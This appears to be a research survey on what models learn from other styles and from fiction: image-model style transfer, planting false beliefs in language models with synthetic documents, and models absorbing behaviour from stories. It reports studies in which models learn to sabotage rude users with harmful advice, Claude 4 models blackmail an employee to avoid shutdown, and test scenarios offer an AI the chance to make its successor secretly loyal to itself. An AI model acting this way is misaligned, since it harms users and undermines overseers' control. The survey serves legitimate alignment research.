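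Training the model on a style with only some subjects could be worse than leaving the style out. For clip art, adding pictures of the other 330 subjects to the photographs lowered accuracy from 20.3 to 17.1 percent. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned to label any picture in that style as one of the subjects it had seen in that style. When they replaced the training sketches with sketches of things that weren't among the 345 possible answers, accuracy on the missing sketches rose from 28.1 to 36.9 percent, which supports their explanation. Some of the losses in the table are small enough to be due to chance. With a larger base dataset, partial exposure did slightly better than none, perhaps because that dataset already contained many drawings.

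Transfer to doodles failed almost completely in one experiment. The model recognised 50.7 percent of doodles of subjects it had seen as doodles, but only 1.7 percent of doodles of subjects it had seen only in other styles. Captions that mentioned the style might have taught the model to treat doodles separately, so the researchers removed every mention of style. The model's final representations of doodles then moved closer to those of other pictures, but accuracy on doodles of the subjects seen only in other styles fell to 0.7 percent. Earlier in the network, the model still processed doodles using largely separate features and connections. It had apparently learned a way of recognising doodles that did not work for subjects it knew only from other styles.

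Both CLIP studies test recognition, and mainly test transfer from photographs to drawings. A model may need only a curved outline and a few keys to pick "saxophone" from a list, but to generate a photograph it must supply all the visible detail. Recognition across styles could therefore succeed where generation fails. However, some of CLIP's difficulties may not affect generators. The shortcut about familiar subjects causes errors when a model has to choose between names, and a generator is given the name in the prompt.

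### From drawings to photographs

PACS, a common benchmark for recognition across styles, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object. Researchers train a model on three of the styles and test it on the fourth. When the fourth is photographs, PACS seems to test the other direction, from stylized images to realistic ones.

However, most networks in these tests have already been trained on many photographs. They usually start from weights trained on ImageNet, a large labelled collection whose annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. *NICO++* (2022) points out that ImageNet in effect extends the photograph category in PACS and the similar "real" category in DomainNet, the benchmark that supplied Kempf and colleagues' drawings. A network that does well on the held-out photographs may therefore be using what it learned from ImageNet.

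*Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) compared two ways of training an ImageNet-pretrained network on the drawn styles in PACS. One adjusted the whole network, and the other froze it and trained only a simple classifier on top. The frozen version did better on photographs, so learning from the drawings had, if anything, damaged the network's existing knowledge. The researchers conclude that performance in many such tests comes mostly from pretraining, and they recommend training from scratch.

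The problem persists in newer methods that start from CLIP. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) measured how closely the pretrained model matched each test image to its correct label. They then fine-tuned the model on some styles and tested it on another. Accuracy was close to perfect for images that the pretrained model had matched well and could fall almost to zero for those it had matched badly. The closeness of this match predicted success much better than whether the pretraining data contained a similar-looking picture. Fine-tuning on the available styles seldom taught the model to recognise pictures it had matched badly before.

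*NICO++* includes tests on networks trained from random weights, and most methods still gave usable results. But its pictures are photographs sorted by setting, such as grass or water, so the tests don't measure performance on drawings.

The best evidence from models with no earlier training on photographs comes from Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who also trained CLIP models on renditions alone. They report that models trained only on photographs or only on renditions did well on the kind of image they were trained on and had limited success on the other. The two datasets probably contained different mixtures of subjects, which they did not control for, so part of the shortfall may come from missing subjects rather than the change of style. Adding renditions to a set of photographs slightly improved recognition of photographs, but the benefit of adding more shrank quickly. Renditions seem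 to teach a model something about photographs, but not much if it already has photographs to learn from.

The two directions also differ in how much information the generator has. It can turn a photographed saxophone into a cartoon mostly by leaving things out, but to turn a cartoon saxophone into a photograph it has to add detail. As with the cartoon lock, the model can use what it learned about the look of metal from other objects, but pictures of trumpets don't show where a saxophone's keys go. The resulting picture would probably convince most people but not a saxophonist.

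This supports the detail answer for anything specific to the subject and the content answer for everything it shares with other subjects. It also suggests that the type of drawing matters. Kempf and colleagues' photograph-trained model did best on paintings, which often contain about as much detail as photographs. A generator that learned what a saxophone looks like from realistic oil paintings should therefore find it easier to render one as a photograph than a generator that learned from doodles, though nobody seems to have tested this.

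### Learning a style from a few pictures

Generators can also acquire a whole style after training. Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024), in *Opt-In Art*, built a text-to-image model from photographs alone. They removed art from a collection of camera images by searching the captions and then the pictures, leaving about 9.1 million images. They trained the image-making parts from scratch and processed the text with a language model that had never been trained on pictures, so its training may have included facts about painting but no paintings.

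In a sample of 10,000 images left after filtering, the researchers found art in 0.71 percent, mostly sculptures, logos and installations. They found no paintings, but with a sample of that size, the full set could still contain a couple of thousand.

They then fine-tuned a small add-on to the model for each of 17 artists, using 9 to 50 paintings per artist. The training rewarded the model for reproducing the paintings when the prompt named the new style, and penalised it for changing its output when the prompt didn't name that style. The penalty helped keep the style separate from the content. The model could then apply the style to scenes the artist had never painted.

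In a survey, 76.2 percent of participants thought the fine-tuned photograph-only model matched an artist's style better than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did when prompted with the artist's name. Stable Diffusion had trained on about 600 million images, many of them art. That training helped when the models used StyleAligned, a method that copies the style of a reference picture. Stable Diffusion then scored 0.47 on an automatic measure of style, and the photograph-only model scored 0.22. Fine-tuning raised the photograph-only model's score to 0.34, so it needed some training on the paintings themselves, but only on a few dozen.

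Ren and colleagues traced which training images had most influenced the results. Photographs had the most influence on pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, while the paintings had the most influence on those in Picasso's style. Photographs evidently contain much of what a model needs to produce some kinds of art. The experiment doesn't show that art contains much of what a model needs to produce photographs, because the model had already learned in detail what its subjects looked like.

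It does show how easily someone can add a missing style. The researchers similarly conclude that artists' styles may not be safe just because a developer left their work out of the training data. The fine-tuning methods they used can also teach a generator a particular object from a handful of a user's pictures, so someone with a few photographs of a saxophone could probably fill the gap in the cartoon-trained model.

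A trained diffusion model may need only one example to generate a combination missing from its training, such as a digit in an unfamiliar colour. *Test-Time Compositional Generalization in Diffusion Models via Concept Discovery* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that adds noise to the example and searches for nearby pictures to which the model assigns high probability. The method selects several that each match some aspect of the example and uses them together to steer the generation of new pictures.

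On coloured digits and faces, this method reproduced the missing combinations better than using the example alone or the closest training category. The model already contained usable pieces of the missing combination, even though no training label had named that combination. But the method needs an example of the target to find those pieces, so a user who wanted the saxophone photograph would need to have one already.

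## Language models: whether claims read in fiction are treated as true

A language model might learn every detail of a story but leave those details out of its practical answers because it treats the story as fiction. This differs from the case of an image model, which may fail to turn a cartoon into a photograph because the cartoon leaves out too much detail.

Labelling a text as fiction does not reliably make a language model treat its claims as fictional. Penman's fine-tuned version of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, recognised labelled claims as fictional only about 9 percent of the time. The labels were notices before and after each document, one of which called the scenario "wholly imaginary from beginning to end".

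The model has no difficulty following such a notice in a prompt. But training rewards it for predicting every word of a document, and the notice is only a small part of the text. Penman offers this imbalance as a possible explanation but does not test it. Mayne and colleagues, who wrote some of the documents, found that a model can learn a claim together with its warning, but that this state is unstable and the model returns to believing the claim with further training.

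The documents imitate factual writing, so the experiment tests the effect of labelling factual-sounding prose as fiction. A novel differs because its prose is recognisably fictional and it has no sentence telling readers to disbelieve a particular claim, such as how a lock works.

### Correcting what the model learns

Penman's remedy removes the notices and changes how the model learns from the documents. In ordinary fine-tuning, each document produces a gradient, which says how to adjust the weights to make the document's words more probable. Penman adds a set of small networks, called Goggles, that correct the gradient before it changes anything:

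new weights = update(old weights, gradient + correction)

The Goggles have to learn which corrections make a model treat a document as fiction. To teach them, Penman gives one copy of Qwen a document in its prompt, along with a note that the content is fictional, and has it answer questions as if from memory. A second copy trains on the document without the note, while the Goggles correct its gradients. It then faces the same questions with no document in view. A program compares the two copies and adjusts the Goggles to reduce this error:

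error = difference on questions about the document + difference on unrelated questions

The difference is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart the two copies' next-word probabilities are. The second term penalises changes the Goggles make to the rest of the model's knowledge. After 700 training rounds, Penman froze the Goggles and used them on new documents.

One set of Goggles marked content as fictional, and another attributed it to a safety test by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The table gives the share of answers in which the model treated the claims as false.

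| Claims | Plain documents | Documents with notices | Goggles (fiction) | Goggles (safety test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ed Sheeran's Olympic gold | 22% | 22% | 94% | 99% |
| An invented dentist | 30% | 0% | 76% | 90% |
| 24 invented novelists | 1% | 1% | 89% | 93% |
| 50 other invented things | 7% | 12% | 94% | 98% |

The first two tests used about 10,000 documents each, and the others used a paragraph and five paraphrases per subject. The fiction Goggles average 88 percent across the four rows, so Penman's headline figure of about 91 percent appears to combine both versions. Scores on two general benchmarks barely changed. A simpler method trains the model on the documents and the sceptical answers together. It did at least as well on Sheeran and the dentist, but it needs new questions and answers for every subject.

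All of these results come from one model with 8 billion parameters, and Penman trained only a small add-on to it. It is unknown whether Goggles would work in pretraining, when a model reads most of its novels. Penman warns that the correction fails at learning rates below the one used to train the Goggles, although it still worked in the Sheeran and dentist tests, which ran at a tenth of that rate.

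Even a model that correctly labels every fictional claim may reveal dangerous content, because the sceptical answers still include the details. In one, the model says that a polymer called Crysolene-7 does not exist, but also names its inventor and gives its strength in gigapascals. Similarly, a model that called a lockpicking method fictional but described it accurately would still help a burglar.

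### How far a belief reaches

A model might repeat a claim when asked about it but never use it for anything else, so *Believe It or Not* measures how deeply a model believes a claim. The researchers used 24 false claims, such as that cakes should be baked at 450°F instead of 350°F. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on one claim at a time, using 40,000 synthetic documents per claim mixed with the same number of ordinary web pages.

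The researchers first tested whether the model used the claim in other tasks, such as programming a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Then they challenged the belief by telling the model that its training had included something false, or by having a second model argue against the claim for four turns. Finally, they trained probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activity as input, to distinguish true statements from false ones.

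Most of the planted beliefs held up in the first two kinds of test. The weakest were those that contradict basic knowledge, such as the belief that gravity follows an inverse cube law. Ordinary probes classed most of the planted claims as true. A stricter probe, trained to pick out planted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed the most plausible ones. The researchers point out that detection doesn't prove disbelief, because the probe may have picked up on a quirk of the synthetic documents.

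The beliefs also carried over to other forms. The model learned about cake temperatures from documents such as articles and textbooks, then used those beliefs in computer code. It gave matching answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean after reading the claims only in English. This supports the content answer for facts in nonfiction.

Plausible claims were easier to instill. On most tests, the probability that the original model assigned to a false claim accounted for about 60 percent of the variation in how well the claim was instilled. Accurate information about locks should be easier to instill, since it fits what the model has already learned about springs and metal.

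Quantity is a bigger obstacle for a novel. Models typically began to believe a claim after training on between 2,000 and 10,000 documents of around 500 tokens each. When the researchers kept the number of documents fixed, paraphrases of a single description were enough for the model to answer direct questions, but it used the claim much more in indirect tasks if the documents were diverse. A handful of burglary scenes might therefore teach a model to answer a direct question about pins without teaching it to use the answer in other tasks.

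### Experts, plain words and pretending

As noted earlier, naming famous institutions in the documents made little difference, probably in part because the planted documents all told the same story. A source's reputation is most useful for choosing between conflicting accounts, and the 40,000 documents a model saw did not conflict.

Replacing the documents' technical terms with lay ones did lower belief on some tests, most of all on one where the model had to choose the more likely of a true and a false account of the subject. Both accounts were highly technical, so the model may have had trouble matching them to what it had read in everyday words. The rewriting also made many documents more generic, and the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of plain language.

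Novelists also usually describe locks in everyday words. A model could learn from a novel that a burglar lifts something inside the lock, but not connect this with the driver pins and shear lines that locksmiths describe. The model would then be less able to use the knowledge in technical settings, even if it treated the novel's claim as true.

The researchers also added their own warnings, which labelled documents as synthetic, listed the false parts, and in one version said the document was a fake from "Makebelievistan". These warnings reduced belief only in the most outlandish claims. The model could identify the labelled documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still learned the plausible claims from them.

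The researchers prevented the model from treating false claims as true by writing the training material as chats, each beginning with an instruction to pretend that the claims were true. After this training, the model answered normally when the instruction was absent. When the same instruction appeared at the top of ordinary documents instead, the model still treated the claims as true, though less strongly.

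The researchers suggest that the chats changed how the model plays a role and left its sincere answers alone. If so, it matters whether the model itself is pretending or is only reading something untrue. A novel in pretraining seems closer to the documents than to the chats, since nothing in it asks the model to play along. (Whether the model takes on the traits of a novel's characters is a separate question.)

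### Learning which source to trust

Krasheninnikov and colleagues provide the main evidence on the other side. They fine-tuned Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, in two stages, using random strings as aliases for famous people (for instance, "xyz" for Cleopatra).

The first stage trained the model on short statements linking aliases to people, and on separate questions and answers about the aliases. Every statement began with one of two tags, which were also random strings, and nothing explained what they meant. Statements with the reliable tag agreed with the answers, so if a statement identified xyz as Cleopatra, the answers described xyz as a queen. Statements with the unreliable tag conflicted with the answers. For example, a statement might identify abc as Socrates while the answers placed abc in the UK.

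In the second stage, the researchers trained the model only on statements about new aliases, some with each tag and all correct. The model then answered questions about the new aliases better if they had been introduced with the reliable tag. The difference was small but consistent over 20 runs, and it grew with model size. Nothing in the second stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently, so it must have learned to do so in the first.

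The effect also depended on how well the tags predicted accuracy. When they had no predictive value, the model learned whichever statements agreed with the answers, regardless of their tags. When the tags were right 95 percent of the time, they influenced the model more than the answers did, even for statements with misleading tags.

Two results complicate this. The model absorbed some of the unreliable statements in the first stage, even though those statements made its answers worse. And when the researchers used a third tag the model had never seen, it was better at naming the person behind an alias than with the reliable tag. They could not explain this. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better with the reliable tag.

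### Why a tag might work when a notice fails

The tags seem to affect how the model learns a statement, not what it later retrieves about the statement. Krasheninnikov and colleagues trained a probe to recover the tag from the model's activity as it answered a question, and in the standard set-up the probe failed. The model therefore probably wasn't retrieving the source of its information about xyz and using it to judge whether the information was reliable.

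They suggest that the first stage changes which gradients point the same way. For each alias, they compared the gradient from its statement with the gradients from its questions:

alignment = cosine(gradient of statement, gradient of question)

A high value means that learning the statement also pushes the model towards the matching answers. Before the second stage began, alignment was already higher for new statements under the reliable tag. Penman's Goggles act at the same point, since they also alter how a document changes the weights.

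In the tag experiment, believing the unreliable source led to wrong predictions on thousands of questions. But believing in Sheeran's gold medal never causes a wrong prediction in Penman's documents, so training doesn't penalise the model for ignoring the warning notice.

A small test by Krasheninnikov and colleagues fits this explanation. They skipped the first stage and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model did better with the "is" statements than the "is not" statements on questions that asked directly who an alias was, but not on questions about details such as the person's country. The word "not" had only a limited effect without training that made it matter.

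The two sets of results may also conflict less than they seem to. Krasheninnikov and colleagues compare two sources, while Penman counts how often a model rejects a claim. A model could give less weight to an unreliable source and still treat its claims as true after training on 10,000 documents.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* shows that training can make a model more likely to treat claims in a special tag as true. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, each paired with a prompt that stated the fact in this tag. When the tag contained new false facts, the model acted on them as its own knowledge 9 percent of the time before training, 65 percent after training on 100 facts and 86 percent after 10,000. The tag works when the model reads a prompt rather than when it learns, but its effect also grew with the number of different training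 examples.

Pretraining gives a model far more than 10,000 pieces of fiction from which to learn what a novel's opening signals. The model may not learn simply to distrust the text that follows. If novels make false statements about people but accurate ones about doors, knowing that a text is a novel predicts little about whether its statements about locks are accurate. Pythia ignored tags that predicted nothing and relied instead on whether a statement agreed with other evidence. If a lock appears only in novels, there may be no other evidence about it.

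Labeling text with its source can help in full pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training (2025)* put each page's web address before its text and reported consistent gains for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters. *URLs Help, Topics Guide (2025)* also found a benefit, in models with 1.5 billion parameters, but the topic or format indicated by the address did not explain the benefit. Models may be learning about particular websites rather than broad categories like fiction.

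In experiments on artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training? (2025)* found that labels can also make a model worse at identifying the type of text from a short passage alone. This could matter for fiction, because a lockpicking passage copied onto a website may carry no sign that it came from a novel. None of these three studies measured whether labels change which claims a model treats as true.

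### Known fiction and new inventions

Models distinguish some fiction from reality, particularly familiar fiction. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested this with 21 open models. They gave each model a list of 100 statements, then asked whether a true statement about the real world was correct. Some lists contained claims from popular fiction, such as that SpongeBob's home town of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. Others used names that no model could have seen before, such as a city called Norminsk.

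The researchers counted how often adding the list to the prompt made a model stop accepting a true statement. The unfamiliar inventions generally caused more of these reversals than the familiar fiction, often for more than half of the statements. Models seem to keep familiar fictional places such as Bikini Bottom separate from real geography, but have more trouble doing so with unfamiliar ones such as Norminsk. The test covers only what a model reads in a prompt, and it measures whether the model stops accepting true claims, not whether it adopts the fictional ones.

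Fine-tuning can make a model more likely to treat even well-known fiction as real. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about an AI model with hidden habits, such as promoting itself. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but the probability the model assigned to his being real rose from 1 percent to 55 percent. For the Tyrell Corporation from *Blade Runner*, it rose from 3 percent to 53 percent.

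Much of this damage came from the timing of the training. Most studies of planted beliefs fine-tune a model that has already been through post-training, the stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. When Nutter and colleagues instead trained the pretrained model on the documents and then added the resulting weight changes to the finished assistant, the figures were 25 percent for Harry Potter and 18 percent for Tyrell. In a separate experiment, they trained on the documents first and did post-training afterwards. Belief in unrelated made-up things was then only 5 percentage points higher than in a comparison model.

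That order is closer to how models are trained on novels, so the usual experiments probably exaggerate how much a false document confuses a model about everything else. They don't seem to exaggerate how much the model believes the document itself, since with either order it assigned about a 95 percent probability that the invented things in the training documents were real.

### The same events in several kinds of prose

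These studies mostly test whether a model treats a document's claims as true. Kirchenbauer and colleagues examined which kinds of document teach facts that a model can use elsewhere. Their documents about invented events made up 5 percent of the training text, and the rest was ordinary web pages. When that share was 50 percent or more, the models memorised the wording and showed no period in which they learned anything more general.

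The questions covered details GPT-4o could not supply without seeing the documents. Larger models improved more with training, and training on web pages alone produced no improvement. The models learned the least from the structured lists of facts, even though they came to predict the lists almost perfectly.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models (2024)* offers a possible reason. When a text states a fact plainly, a model may learn only that certain words appear together. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, text that referred to a fact indirectly could teach it in a much more usable form. Novels often refer to facts indirectly. For example, a narrator can imply that a lock has five pins by having a burglar wait for the fifth click.

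*Believe It or Not* points partly the other way, because its documents were more effective when they supported a claim clearly and directly. But it also found that synthetic documents worked better than text that simply explained the claim and wasn't presented as an article or other document. Perhaps models learn a claim best from varied documents that all make it clearly, whereas a novel may make it only once and not very clearly.

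Leaving out the news articles or the blog posts hardly reduced the gain, but this is also a weak test of the lock problem, because the models could still learn the events from four other kinds of factual prose. A filter that removes manuals and articles would leave only fiction. The events also never happened, so the answers had no practical use.

### True details inside a story

The existing studies use invented claims, which lets researchers be sure that a model did not already know them. But because nearly everything of interest in the documents is made up, these studies cannot show whether a model can separate the real parts of a story from the made-up parts. Testing that would take an experiment, still missing, in which true and useful information appears in the training data only within stories.

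Literary scholars have long studied this separation in human readers. Roland and So discuss Catherine Gallagher's argument that a character in a novel refers to no actual person but does refer to a type of person who exists. The same could be true of objects. The front door a fictional burglar opens may be imaginary but have the kind of lock that real doors have. Even though the burglar is invented, a model has no particular reason to discount the story's description of the lock's pins.

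A single label for the whole text, whether a notice or a set of Goggles, ignores this difference. If the label worked perfectly on a novel, the model would treat the lock as fictional along with the burglar. That might be useful for a dangerous subject, but it would make the model wrong about many ordinary things that novels describe correctly.

The existing results suggest that scarce and vague descriptions limit what a model learns about locks from novels more than disbelief does. Models readily absorb plausible claims, even when a warning accompanies them, and a correct account of a lock is plausible. But this is a guess based on factual prose, and the results might differ for real novels.

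Researchers could test this safely with an obscure but harmless mechanism, such as the lock on an antique writing desk. They would train one model on a few thousand short stories that describe the mechanism correctly, and a second on manuals that give the same details. They would need to add the stories before post-training, to avoid the confusion that Nutter and colleagues found. Both models would then answer practical questions about the desk. A third model, trained on stories that get the mechanism wrong, would show whether a model learns a story's details even when they conflict with its earlier training on springs and levers.

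## Language models: whether behaviour read in stories is acted out

Stories can also affect how a model behaves, whether or not it treats the characters as real. The evidence for this is more direct than the evidence on whether models learn facts from stories, because several groups have trained models on stories and then measured how they behaved.

### Sabotage learned from stories

For its main experiment, *Story Imprinting* fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories with only human characters. In each story, one person asks another for help with something ordinary, such as planning a trip. In most, both people stay polite and the advice is good. In 100 stories, the person asking suddenly insults the helper, who keeps a friendly tone but starts giving subtly harmful advice.

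Another model then played a user who asked the fine-tuned model for advice on twelve new situations in areas such as medicine, finance and home safety. The user stayed polite in half the conversations and turned rude partway through the others. The table shows how often the fine-tuned model gave harmful advice.

| Training | Polite user | Rude user |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0% | 0.3% |
| 6,000 stories without sabotage | 0% | 0.9% |
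| 6,000 stories, 100 of them with sabotage | 0% | 16% |

The model gave harmful advice to rude users even more often with 2,000 sabotage stories, but testing it only with polite users would have revealed no problem. In one conversation about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, it gave cautious advice at first, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. None of the stories covered the test situations, so the model can't have been repeating lines from them.

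The researchers found the same pattern in Kimi-K2.6, a Chinese model, but Kimi sometimes gave rude users harmful advice even without training on sabotage stories. It seemed to interpret the insult as a rejection of its safe advice and respond by changing the advice. To check whether this tendency explained the GPT-4.1 result, they repeated the GPT-4.1 test with a fixed set of user messages and got similar results.

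A second experiment tested whether a model could pick up a preference that no character states. In these stories, the helper always gives good advice about spreadsheets, but the narration hints at how the helper feels about them. One helper's fingers stop mid-keystroke when spreadsheets come up, and another has the program open before the question is finished. The researchers removed any story that stated the preference outright.

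They then asked Kimi to choose between a spreadsheet task and comforting someone. It chose the spreadsheet 36 percent of the time before training, 43 percent after stories with neutral narration, 66 percent after stories about helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets, and 16 percent after stories about helpers who seemed to dislike them. The stories about helpers who seemed to like spreadsheets also increased Kimi's preference for logic puzzles, which appeared in none of those stories.

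### Characters who resemble the assistant

Models copy some characters more than others. In the experiment with bees and crows, Kimi took up the helpful characters' habit in about 50 percent of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10 percent. The gap was smaller when the second group was polite but asked for help instead of giving it: about 30 percent for the helpful characters' habit and 20 percent for the other group's.

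Kimi had also learned the dismissive characters' habit. When the researchers added an instruction that made it act dismissively, it talked mostly about crows. Dispositions, like capabilities, can therefore be latent.

It is hard to predict which characters a model will imitate. In another set of stories, the researchers changed only the name of the university on a character's mug or sweatshirt. GPT-4.1 picked up the habits of characters from prestigious universities such as Yale and Cambridge 49.6 percent of the time, and those of characters from less prestigious ones 21.7 percent of the time. It also moved towards the moral views of the characters from prestigious universities, although nobody had trained it to think of itself as a graduate of one. In preliminary experiments, making the characters AIs instead of humans did not significantly increase the effect.

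If this holds for novels, a courteous locksmith who cheats customers when they are rude to him may influence an AI assistant more than a brutal burglar does.

The result fits poorly with the persona account, which holds that a bad act in training shouldn't change the Assistant if something else explains the act. In most of the training examples, a user asked for a story and the model wrote one. The model still took up the sabotage, even though the request explains why the story contains it, much as an explicit request explains insecure code.

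These stories differ from novels in that a model wrote them, they have almost no plot, and they repeat one pattern of behaviour many times. The researchers also used the stories, as plain documents, to train a model that had only been through pretraining, and it too copied characters selectively. But the effect was much weaker when they mixed the stories with ordinary pretraining text, which is how novels normally appear in training data.

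### Science fiction and blackmail

Anthropic has suggested that fiction caused some of its own models to attempt blackmail in a test. In the test, a model handling a company's email learns that an employee is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 models often threatened to reveal the affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations. Safety training might have encouraged the behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from another part of training, or safety training might not have covered such situations, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

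They favour the last explanation. Claude's safety training at the time was almost entirely ordinary chats, in which the model had no email account or other tools. They suggest that in the blackmail test, the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and did what an AI in such a story would do. They think its expectations of AIs most likely came from science fiction.

They tested parts of this account. In a similar scenario, the AI misbehaved more often when they gave it a name other than Claude, which suggests that the effect of the safety training was partly specific to the character called Claude. They also trained a model on 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that behave well, followed by ordinary chats. It misbehaved significantly less than a model trained on the chats alone, although the stories weren't about blackmail or anything else in the tests.

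A larger dataset combined such stories with documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Training on this dataset reduced the blackmail rate from 65 percent to 19 percent. In another experiment, the researchers added about 12,000 stories that showed good "mental health", for instance by describing how a character stays calm in a difficult conversation. Misbehaviour fell by a further factor of 1.3 to 3, depending on the test.

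These experiments show that stories can improve a model's behaviour. The claim that science fiction caused the blackmail is an inference, because Kutasov and colleagues did not train a model with science fiction removed from its data. The stories' success is weak evidence about the cause, since training without any fiction also worked. When the researchers trained Claude on 3 million tokens of chats in which it advises users about ethical dilemmas, misbehaviour on three tests fell from an average of 22 percent to about 1 percent.

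Pretraining data also contains plenty of nonfiction about dangerous AIs, including news stories and safety research, and a model could have learned the same expectations there. The documents about the constitution were in the same dataset as the stories, so the fall from 65 to 19 percent doesn't show how much the stories contributed. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what the stories need to contain, and say that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

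### Removing bad examples and adding good ones

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closer to the missing experiment. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and changed only the material about AI in the training data. For one model, they filtered out about 9 percent of the pretraining data, to remove most discussion of AI and menacing non-human characters such as HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For two other models, they kept all the data and added machine-written documents about AIs that behave badly or well, which made up about 1 percent of the data.

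They then gave each model thousands of scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned (contrary to what an AI's developers want). In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can secretly make it loyal to itself. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The last column gives the results for the first group of questions after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

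| Training data | Questions the added documents covered | Other questions | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Documents on badly behaved AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Documents on well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Removing discussion of AI from the training data led the model to make better choices, so training text about AI does seem to affect how a model behaves. But the filter removed articles and research papers as well as stories, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from removing the stories.

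Adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones. Tice and colleagues point out that in many of the good examples, an AI considers the harmful action and decides against it. The filtered model had hardly ever seen an AI face such a choice, so it had little to learn from. Its answers on a personality test were also closer to chance than the other models' were. The good examples also had the advantage of being written for the same scenarios the researchers used in the first group of questions. This overlap can't be the whole explanation, since the model improved just as much on questions the documents didn't cover.

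The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave slightly worse than the ordinary model before post-training but better afterwards. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct later. When they added the same kind of documents only near the end of pretraining, the models still behaved worse than the ordinary one after post-training, choosing the misaligned action about 42 percent of the time.

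The added documents included science fiction passages and film summaries alongside news articles and textbook chapters. In a side experiment, Tice and colleagues used only stories. One set was out-of-copyright fiction rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful AI companion. The stories worked much less well than the main documents. One likely reason is that most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters. Another is that reading about an AI that is a good companion teaches a model little about whether to deceive its developers.

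This is the closest thing to a comparison of how registers affect behaviour, and fiction had the weaker effect. However, the stories also covered different situations, so register alone may not explain the result. Kutasov and colleagues had more success with fiction, but they used much larger models and stories that focused on the AI's reasons for acting well.

The models Tice and colleagues trained are small, and choosing between two written options is very different from acting. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* repeated the approach with a model similar to o4-mini, the company's small reasoning model from 2025. Documents about misaligned AIs made the model behave worse in situations similar to those described, but the effects tended to disappear after it was trained to reason.

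### How later training overrides what a model has read

A small amount of later training can reverse a disposition learned from a large amount of reading. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which a model assigns ships to trade routes. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model, on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fair rules instead of choosing the cheapest crew. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the cheapest price led to the same choice. When they gave it choices where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time.

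After they replaced just 164 of those examples with ones that favoured the cheapest crew over the charter, the figure was 13 percent. In conversation, the model's answers still showed knowledge of the charter and endorsed it about as often as before. In a related experiment, another model that reasoned before answering sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

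The charter documents had some effect on whether the model followed rules that the later examples never demonstrated. GLM-4.5-Air followed these rules 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not read about the charter. The effect shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents that showed someone applying these rules with general descriptions of the rules. If novels work the same way, a model is more likely to take up a burglar's habits from scenes in which he acts on them than from a narrator's description of them.

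The model retained its knowledge of the charter after losing its inclination to follow it. This is partly reassuring for a developer worried about fiction, because safety training may be able to correct bad habits learned from novels fairly easily. But any technical knowledge in the novels could remain after the habits are gone.

### Villains in the training data

In the experiments with insecure code, narrow training made a model broadly malicious, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. One explanation is that the model learned some representation of a villain in pretraining and the new training strengthens it. If so, fiction is an obvious possible source of that representation.

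Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, looked for the source of emergent misalignment. They trained four open models on subtly harmful advice and found internal features that became more active than in models trained on good advice. Strengthening just one of these features in Google's Gemma 3 made 62 percent of its answers misaligned. The researchers then searched a million web pages for those that activated the features most. They found many descriptions of villains, some from fan sites, as well as accounts of domination and abuse and a lot of angry political blogging.

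This is consistent with models learning villainy partly from fiction, but doesn't prove that they do. The pages came from a public collection used in place of the models' undisclosed training data, and a page can activate a feature without having helped to create it.

Vetter and colleagues also fine-tuned models on these pages, but the human-written text did not reliably make them misaligned. The highest rate of misaligned answers was 4.6 percent, from a model that gave incoherent answers 32 percent of the time. They also had another model write new questions and answers inspired by the same pages. Gemma 3 trained on those gave misaligned answers 10.4 percent of the time, with fewer incoherent ones. The rate was only 4.0 percent when the questions and answers were inspired by random pages, so the villainous content did increase misalignment.

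Human writing about villains was therefore not enough in this experiment. The reason may be that a web page doesn't look like an assistant's answer, or that models learn more readily from text written by other models. Vetter and colleagues could not tell which. The sabotage stories in *Story Imprinting* were also machine-written, so we don't know whether novels written by people would have the same effect. Fine-tuning on a few thousand pages also can't show the effect of the much larger amount of fiction in pretraining.

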